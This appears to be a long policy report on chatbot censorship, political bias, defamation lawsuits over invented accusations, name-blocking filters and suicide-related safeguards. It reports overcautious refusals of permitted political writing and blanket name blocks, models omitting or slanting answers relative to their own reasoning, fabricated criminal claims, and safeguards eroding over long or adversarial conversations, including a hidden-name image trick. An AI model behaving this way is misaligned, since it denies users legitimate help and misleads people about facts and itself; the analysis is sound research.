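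Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusal to criticise Xi Jinping fails the test fairly clearly. A user could not have learned the rule beforehand, because the model's stated policy did not match its behaviour. Protecting people from arrest is a legitimate aim, but refusing a user in Australia is a very broad way to pursue it when a warning would be enough.

One objection is that the covenant binds states, not companies. A developer also has its own interest in free expression, and a rule requiring it to write whatever users request could infringe that interest.

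In reply, the Board cites the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights even where no treaty binds them. Under Principle 23, a company facing conflicting demands should look for ways to honour international standards. Principle 19 covers harm directly linked to a company through its business relationships, such as a refusal that passes from a model into a customer's product.

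The reply gives companies a reason to follow the standard but doesn't give the woman in Brisbane a right to sue, because the Guiding Principles are not binding law. The reply is also more persuasive for a general-purpose model than for a chatbot with an openly political purpose. Nobody would expect a party's campaign assistant to write for its opponents, but it is harder for a company that offers one model to schools, banks and newspapers around the world to claim that it is only expressing its own opinions.

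Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues applied the same standard to companies' written rules and found that bans on hate speech and disinformation were generally vague, and that companies seldom stated which legitimate aim the bans served. A company can fix both problems by publishing narrower rules and explaining the reason for each, without accepting any legal duty to users.

### China's rules in Chinese models

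Chinese developers have far less freedom to choose their rules. China's 2023 regulations require providers of generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues scored China's laws at 12.0% for protecting speech in generative AI and U.S. laws at 93.8%.

A model with a high refusal rate may simply be cautious, so the rate alone does not show that the model has absorbed these rules. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore gave ten models identical political requests, changing only whether they were set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. The models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. General caution would not explain this difference, because the requests were otherwise the same.

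Another experiment varied whether a request would help people to organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models responded more strongly to whether a request involved organising than to which side it took, and resisted even requests to mobilise people peacefully in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. Rulers can learn about corrupt officials from people's complaints, but a crowd threatens them even if it gathers to support them.

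However, most of the models in the Oversight Board's study, including American ones, also refused to write protest flyers more often than satirical poems, so a higher refusal rate for material about organising is not unique to Chinese models. The difference between China and other settings is stronger evidence of Chinese influence, though Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of training data or developers' other choices.

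They also found that the Chinese models refused some criticism that was unlikely to lead anyone to organise, even though the models could distinguish criticism from mobilisation. Collateral censorship may explain this, because a developer that allows complaints risks trouble with the regulator and, unlike the state, learns nothing useful from them. The models' restrictions may also be easier to circumvent than the state's, since the models that refused most were not the hardest to circumvent.

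Counting refusals misses much of the self-censorship. When Liu and colleagues used Chinese, the models refused less and deflected more, replying without doing what the user asked. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but substantial omission and rewording. DeepSeek's reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so the researchers could look for material in the working that was missing from the answer. The mismatches were most prominent for politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or urged people to act. Any answer is likely to leave out some of the working, so the variation by subject is the important evidence.

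The Board's opinion questions reveal slant more directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the favourable answer to all 60 of the questions about China that it answered, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 84% of the 56 it answered. R1 was favourable to Turkey's government only 2% of the time, so the models were not simply polite about every government. Refusal rates alone would not show this slant, because the DeepSeek models' rates were similar to that of Llama 4 Maverick, which gave negative opinions of China's leadership when asked whether to support it.

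Downloading a Chinese model does not remove these patterns. The Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud rather than DeepSeek's own service, and they still refused about a third of the requests concerning restrictive governments. Liu and colleagues also found the gap between China and other settings in open-weight models. Users can train such a model further to change its behaviour, but they first have to notice the problem. A company that uses the model to summarise foreign news may never ask it about a protest in Beijing, and its readers could not tell what the summaries left out.

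### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States government has also put pressure on developers. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the social agendas it is meant to exclude.

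The White House budget office, OMB, set out the details in December. Under its guidance, models should "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", acknowledge uncertainty, and not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas" (Government Executive, 2025). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to add these principles to their purchasing rules and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It does not bind national security systems, but it encourages them to comply, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). Axios also thought the guidance read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts than the order's title suggested.

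The order does not forbid companies from selling a different model to the public, and a government generally has more freedom when buying products than when regulating speech. But if maintaining two versions is expensive, a developer may change the public model too. A rule for federal offices could then affect a novelist or schoolteacher who has no contract with the government.

So far, the order has mainly changed paperwork. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the guidance to that department's purchases in May. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political* reports that OMB also told companies seeking contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves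 and for applying only weak scrutiny to existing contracts. New contract terms do not show that any model's answers have improved. Chatbots had begun to refuse less by April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot account for that change.

A rule against slant may cause more refusals. The Board thinks Anthropic and Google probably tuned Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to avoid political opinions that could attract accusations of bias. A vendor worried about breaching a neutrality clause could do the same. Refusing would be sensible when an official asks whom to vote for, but it would be a loss if she asked for the arguments against her own department's policy.

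The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made a much broader proposal, which would cover products that the government never buys. In July 2026, it said that AI companies whose chatbots pursue undisclosed "ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups could also break the law. The FTC said that Colorado's AI law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs, and argued that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict.

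The FTC's proposal rests on a sound idea, because a company that advertises an impartial chatbot and secretly steers its answers has misled its customers. But officials would have to decide which answers were accurate. Writing for a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026) warns of a "Federal Truth Commission". Calvert observes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board measured what models actually did.

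### When companies anticipate governments

A Chinese developer that filters criticism of the Communist Party is obeying the law. An American developer can ignore the neutrality order if it is willing to lose federal customers, which may be costly. The refusals to mock the Thai king are harder to classify, because there is no sign that Thailand asked for them. A company that removes material before anyone complains may be acting on its own judgement or guessing what a government wants, and the user receives the same refusal either way.

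American courts treat government coercion differently from a company's own decision to suppress speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it held that people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating. If a company correctly guesses what officials want and acts without being threatened, a plaintiff has no threat to prove.

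Publishing government requests would expose some of this pressure. Several social networks already publish them, and the Board wants AI companies to disclose requests that affect training as well as those about a finished product. These disclosures would not cover cases where nobody made a request, but repeated tests could find them. Researchers could give AI models the same prompts about many governments before and after a new law or a large public contract, and check whether the answers changed.

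Uneven treatment is a reason for suspicion even when its cause is unknown. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests for flyers and limericks about each kind of government. This is inconvenient for protesters, but it could reflect a general reluctance to write political material. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against King Charles III and none against the king of Thailand, and it is much harder to think of a principle that would justify that difference.

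## False statements about named people

In 2023, ChatGPT falsely named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, where he had worked. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said that he had reported the bribes to the authorities and had never faced charges.

### Why models invent facts about people

A language model writes by predicting likely words, without looking up a record of the person. News reports about the scandal presumably put Hood's name close to words such as "bribery" and "guilty". The model can therefore be almost as likely to write that he was guilty of the crime as that he exposed it.

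Models are particularly prone to errors about rare facts, such as a stranger's birthday, because they can't work them out from repeated patterns as they can with grammar. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after only its initial training. They add that developers' tests often give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", which encourages guessing.

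A model's guesses about a person tend to be plausible. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) describes how the chatbot reported a sexual harassment claim against him from a trip to Alaska with Georgetown law students. Jonathan Turley is a law professor, but he has never taught at Georgetown, and there was no trip and no claim. ChatGPT cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. A model predicts the words of a citation the same way it predicts any other words, so an invented source can look as convincing as a real one.

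Models also confuse people who share a name. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a reply, delete it and display an error message. Users soon found five more names that caused the same error. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a fixed filter on the chatbot's output. The names caused no errors for programmers who used OpenAI's models directly, so the restriction was part of the ChatGPT service.

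The table combines findings from Ars Technica and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. For comparison, it includes Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI.

| Name | Known complaint | Early December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over the bribery claim | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote about the harassment claim but did not sue | Blocked |
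| Guido Scorza, Italian data-protection expert | Wrote about having his data erased | Blocked |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None; said he had not asked for a block | Blocked |
| David Faber, television presenter | None | Blocked |
| David Mayer | None | Block lifted by December 3 |
| Mark Walters | Sued for defamation | Not blocked |

The block on Hood's name is probably the oldest. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements about him, within the 28 days he had allowed, and by the middle of that year ChatGPT was stopping at his name. A filter for only the false statement would have been much harder to build than a block on his name, because "Hood reported the bribery" and "Hood committed the bribery" share most of their words.

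OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that a tool had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). OpenAI would not discuss individual cases, so the link between complaints and blocks is an inference, although a reasonable one in the cases of Hood, Turley and Scorza.

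The block affected everyone with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. People could also trigger the filter on purpose to disrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. A website could have used a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from summarising its pages.

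Blocking the names kept users from getting true information as well as false. Hood was an elected official, and a voter could not ask ChatGPT about his record or learn from it that he had exposed a crime. Turley says OpenAI never contacted him, and complains that a person can be "either seen falsely as a felon or be unseen entirely". People could still find Turley through other services, so the harm was limited, but it would grow if every major chatbot blocked the same names.

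It is unclear whether OpenAI still blocks names in this way. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, tried Turley's name several times in April 2025 and still got an error. OpenAI does not discuss individual cases, so outsiders can find a block only by guessing which names to test.

### Proving fault

A person who wants more than the AI system's silence can sue for defamation. In the United States, the plaintiff must generally show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about him to at least one other person. He must also show fault and, in many cases, actual harm. Displaying the statement to one user other than the plaintiff can legally count as publication.

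Fault is the hardest element to prove against an AI developer. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to other public figures.

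When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had a guilty state of mind. If a newspaper calls a mayor a criminal, his lawyers can ask what the reporter and the editor knew. When a model composes the text, it is unclear who the responsible people are. No OpenAI employee wrote or read the sentence about Hood before a user saw it. The company knew that some of ChatGPT's answers would be false, but not which ones.

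### Walters v. OpenAI

The first major American ruling came from a state court in Georgia on May 19, 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun website AmmoLand, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, of defrauding the group and embezzling its money.

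The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact (Covington, 2025). ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that Riehl admitted he did not believe the summary. He never published the claim.

The court also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters argued that the company had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it invented facts. The court rejected this because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. It gave OpenAI credit for its warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, and Walters had not rebutted the company's expert. He also could not show that the answer had harmed him.

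The warnings deserved weight in Riehl's case because he was a journalist who could check the chatbot's answer against the complaint. They would be a weaker defence if an employer asked a chatbot about a job applicant and quietly rejected her. A newspaper could not escape liability for a false accusation by printing a notice that some of its stories were wrong.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman thinks the suit was bogus but sees problems in the court's reasoning about errors. He reads the ruling as implying that any developer who takes steps against invented facts cannot have acted with actual malice. If he is right, a developer's general efforts would protect it even after someone had told it about a specific falsehood. He also warns that judging developers by industry standards could make cases expensive, because the parties would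 have to argue over what those standards are.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, told Meta that its chatbot was making false statements about him. He sued the company in 2025, alleging that the chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol and said he had pleaded guilty to a crime. According to Fortune, he said that Meta then "blacklisted" his name, but that this did not work because the name still appeared in news stories, and users could ask the chatbot for more about him. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports that Meta settled that August and hired him to advise on political bias in its AI. Because the case was settled, it produced no ruling that other plaintiffs could use.

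In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in Delaware. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October that year, including claims that he had raped a minor, shot a man in the leg and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of them are true. It asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages.

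Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026). She distinguished the Georgia ruling mainly because that court had seen the evidence, while at this stage she had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly succeed. She could not yet consider Google's warnings because she did not know what they said or which users had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the Georgia court's test, does not require the reader to have believed the statement.

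Some of Starbuck's allegations come from the output of Google's own AI. He says this output stated that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe this output while calling everything else the AI produced false. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also highlights this theory, which relies on a chatbot's statements about its own maker.

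Google's objection is persuasive because a model that can invent a criminal record can also invent a user count or a confession. Starbuck will need company records to prove either.

His evidence that Google knew about the problem is more promising. He complained publicly in December 2023 and exchanged emails with a Google employee. He wrote to the company on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 outputs appeared two days after the second letter. Walters had no comparable evidence. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted, Google will have trouble claiming that nobody knew. But the judge had not seen the letters. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* also describes Delaware's rules on what a complaint must contain as unusually permissive, so other courts may require more.

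If such notice is enough to prove fault, developers will have a strong reason to act on complaints. They will also have a reason to block the name of anyone who complains, which would be another case of collateral censorship.

### Other cases

A Minnesota solar company, LTL LED, may have a better case than either man. It alleges that a Google tool falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company, and cited sources that did not support the claim. Customers then cancelled contracts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the company is seeking more than $100 million in damages. It can point to specific losses, and if the court treats it as a private party, it will probably have to prove only negligence. A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026.

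By late 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. In June 2026, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* still described the early suits as struggling.

A court in Munich has been more receptive, issuing a temporary injunction in 2026 that ordered Google to stop spreading false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Security Management reports that the court denied these statements free-speech protection because an algorithm produced them. Google said it would appeal. An injunction suits a plaintiff who mainly wants the falsehood to stop, but Google can obey it only by restricting its output.

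### Section 230 and text the model composes

Section 230 protects online services only from liability for content that others supply, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a supplier of it. Whether a model's answer comes from someone else is disputed. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and the court did not base its ruling in Walters's case on it.

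A developer can argue that the answer comes from other people's writing and the user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts from other websites. This is plausible when a chatbot copies a false sentence from a news site, but much less so for Turley's trip to Alaska, a story nobody had written before ChatGPT did. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer believe that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text.

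*Bouck*, a case about AI-generated advertising on social media, supports the same conclusion. The judge let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts.

Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that liability depends on how the developer designed the system. If a user asks about a lawsuit, a system that displays a paragraph from a newspaper with a link resembles a search engine. A system that writes its own summary and names the wrong defendant has added the damaging words itself.

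Filtering can also affect a developer's liability. A filter that deletes a paragraph adds no accusation, and Section 230 separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. But if a filter rewrites the paragraph and the new version contains the error, the developer might be liable because the filter added its own words. If courts treated every safety measure as authorship, however, developers would have a reason to take fewer of them. Henderson and colleagues oppose blanket immunity for AI, but they urge courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

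### Correction under European data-protection law

Europeans can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask for false data about them to be corrected or, in some circumstances, erased. They do not need to prove actual malice or lost money. A person whose request fails can complain to a regulator for free.

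The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements ChatGPT made about people. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking other information about him. The second, in March 2025, was for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The answer was more believable because it mixed the invented crime with his real home town and the correct number of children.

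Correction is difficult because a model's parameters contain no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit. Companies normally have about a month to answer a GDPR request, and *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) warns that meeting this deadline may be impossible with current techniques. The paper also describes a test in which ChatGPT received a list of approved erasure requests along with the user's question. ChatGPT followed the requests and withheld scandals it had learned about in training.

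*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) considers similar instructions, further training and filters on names. It discusses filters in connection with Alexander Hanff, a privacy expert who complained after ChatGPT said he was dead. A simple filter looks for an exact name, while a more sophisticated one also recognises other ways of referring to the person. The more sophisticated filter would block more mentions of Hanff, but it would not correct the claim that he was dead. A chatbot may therefore stop discussing a person whether that person asserts a right to accurate data or threatens to sue.

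### What each remedy gives the person

Hood reached an agreement with OpenAI within 28 days, without proving anything in court. Walters sued in June 2023 and lost almost two years later. Starbuck needed nine months just to establish that his case against Google could continue. The speed of a filter matters a great deal to someone who fears that an employer or a violent stranger will believe the next false answer.

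A block does not correct a false accusation that people have already read. A court judgment can publicly declare it false, and damages can compensate for a lost contract. However, few people can afford to sue Google, and a public figure who cannot prove actual malice may lose even if everybody agrees that the statement was untrue.

Blocking a name is easiest to defend as an emergency measure for a private person, because strangers have little need to ask about them, and hardest to defend for a mayor. A politician who really was convicted of a crime could also complain to a developer, and a company that blocks names to avoid trouble has little reason to check whether the complaint is true.

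## Conversations about suicide

Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide rely mainly on product liability, under which a court asks whether a product's design was defective. They argue that the developer restricted its chatbot too little. By contrast, someone falsely accused of a crime by a chatbot usually has to prove that a person at the developer was at fault.

If a chatbot answers a suicidal user's questions about how to die, it may help the user do so. If it says only that it cannot discuss the subject, the user may give up on asking anyone for help. A chatbot can also do harm without giving dangerous information, by repeatedly agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, and a filter that looks for dangerous facts would not block those conversations.

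OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so this was more than a million people a week.

### What developers do, and when they started

The oldest measures, which developers used before any family sued, are crisis messages and limits on information about suicide methods. A crisis message refers the user to a helpline such as 988, which people in the United States can call or text at any hour.

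Since then, they have added restrictions that depend on who the user is or how the conversation is going. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer before replying. The company also estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, lets parents set limits, and can alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The table lists these steps alongside the lawsuits that came before them.

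| Measure | Introduced | Earlier lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces a pop-up crisis message | October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued the same week |
| ChatGPT routes some sensitive conversations to another model | September 2025 | The Raine family sued in August |
| ChatGPT adds parental controls and alerts | Late September 2025 | About five weeks after the Raine suit |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | 13 months after the Garcia suit |
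| ChatGPT begins estimating ages widely | January 2026 | Seven more families and users sued in November |
| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Florida sued in June |

The order of events suggests that lawsuits sped up these changes, but other pressures came at the same time. Newspapers covered the Raine case on the day the family sued, and a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also raised the case with Sam Altman and said he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

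### Tests with questions of graded risk

Researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinicians rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be. The low-risk questions included requests for statistics, and the highest-risk ones concerned methods. In 2025 the team put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions rated least dangerous, and that all three chatbots declined those rated most dangerous. It found that chatbots did worst on the questions rated in between.

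The team repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 replies, half from the public chatbots and half from the programming interface (API) that other companies use to build a model into their own products. The table gives the share of replies that answered the question directly.

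| Clinicians' risk rating | Public chatbot | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 100% |
| Low | 98% | 100% |
| Medium | 71% | 87% |
| High | 48% | 80% |
| Very high | 5% | 25% |

Much of the protection therefore comes from the public service, not the model. A teenager who confides in a video game character may be talking to the same model without those safeguards, unless the game's maker has added its own. The researchers gave the API models no instructions, so a product with sensible instructions would probably fall between the two columns.

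A direct answer is sometimes appropriate. Two of the medium-risk questions asked for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a good direct answer tells the person whom to contact and what to do next. Four of the public chatbots answered these questions directly at least 90% of the time. Grok's public chatbot never did, although xAI's model answered both every time through the API. Some of Grok's replies may have included a link to a support service, which the researchers did not count as a direct answer. Even so, xAI's restriction on the public chatbot seems to have kept direct answers from the people it should have helped.

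The rates also differ between versions of the same model. *Beyond Simulations* put the same 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5 answered directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. The study also tested Ash, a mental health support app, which never directly answered 20 of the 30 questions. Clinicians had rated only 11 questions as high or very high risk, so at least nine of those 20 were ones they considered less dangerous. A ranking by lowest rate of direct answers would put Ash first, whether or not its users got the help they wanted.

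An older study, *The Goldilocks Zone* (2025), examined the content of five tools' replies to 30 queries each. Most replies were supportive, but only 24% gave a crisis number and 4% contained advice based on proven methods of suicide prevention. ChatGPT told users in 17 of 30 cases that their query might have broken its rules, a harsh message for a person in distress. Gemini gave a crisis number 29 times but supportive words only six times. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* interprets the 4% figure as a sign that chatbots may have become too cautious.

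There is less evidence from users. In 2024, Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for mental health. Most valued the conversations, but some felt rejected when a safety message interrupted them. Because the interviewees had chosen to use chatbots for this purpose, they may have disliked interruptions more than other people would. The study also cannot show how many users called a crisis line because a chatbot suggested it.

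### Long conversations

Cantor and colleagues asked one question at a time, whereas the people in the lawsuits talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation, so hundreds of intimate messages make it more likely to continue in the same tone. A filter that checks one message at a time can also miss a plan that a user reveals gradually.

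Studies of related subjects support OpenAI's account. *TAF-MED* (2026) simulated people who told a chatbot that they meant to treat their own illness, and followed each conversation for three replies. Of 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included an unsafe one. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict safe replies later, though its simulated users, unlike most people in distress, were trying to wear down the model's safeguards.

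In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), one model played a child and another answered. Telling the answering model the child's age improved its answers overall, but they still got worse over five turns, at about the same rate as without it. Age estimation may therefore make a chatbot more careful with a teenager without stopping its answers from getting worse during a long conversation.

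### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbots that played fictional characters. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company.

The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. Scholars disagree on whether it is speech. She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

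Some complaints are easy to classify, such as those about a missing age check (design) or a character's gloomy opinion of life (an idea). Classification is harder when a chatbot continues as before after a boy mentions suicide, because any remedy would change what the chatbot tells him. No higher court resolved the problem, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

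### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), an announcement by the family's lawyers, ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines also allege OpenAI could have blocked such conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

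The comparison with copyright is good evidence that OpenAI could have refused requests for information about suicide methods. It is a weaker argument for ending whole conversations, because a user who is thinking of suicide may lose the only conversation they are having, while a user who is refused song lyrics loses very little.

*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That shows the crisis messages were appearing, but a message that a boy has ignored dozens of times is unlikely to help him the next time. A jury might see the repetition as proof of care, or as proof that the system kept detecting the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

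The Raine case is now one of a group of suits coordinated before a single judge in San Francisco. The group grew from twelve suits in February 2026 to 33 by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported in July that lawyers expect the group to pass 50 suits and the litigation to last for years. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man's suicide, so state and federal courts may answer the same questions differently.

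One of the newest lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, about seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical conversations and neither ended them nor alerted anyone when he talked about suicide. If the allegations are true, the newer safeguards did not protect a boy whose parents saw no reason to worry about a chatbot.

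### How weak restriction becomes a defect

Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to prove that the product's design was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. In California, courts use two tests, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how likely and how serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for other consumers.

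Suppose a family argues that ChatGPT should end any conversation in which a user describes a plan for suicide. OpenAI could answer that this design would abandon people who might otherwise have accepted help. The law therefore allows the harm done by refusals to be considered, which the copyright cases largely ignored. However, the jury would hear about one person who died and would have to imagine the people the family's design would turn away.

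OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If it wins on that point, the families could still sue, but they would generally have to prove negligence. OpenAI could then defend itself by showing that it had followed sound clinical advice, even if the result was bad. Causation will be difficult to prove under either negligence or product liability, because a suicide usually has several causes and the person who could best explain it has died.

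### The attorneys general

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts. All nine cases are at an early stage.

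Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. The states also allege that the company made its models flatter users and imitate emotion to keep people talking, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. The suits cover much more than suicide, including bad medical advice and violence.

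Unlike a claim of defective design, a claim of deception could lead OpenAI to describe ChatGPT more cautiously without changing it, though OpenAI could also respond by making it safer. The complaint about flattery is more useful to someone in distress, because a chatbot that is less eager to agree can still talk to them.

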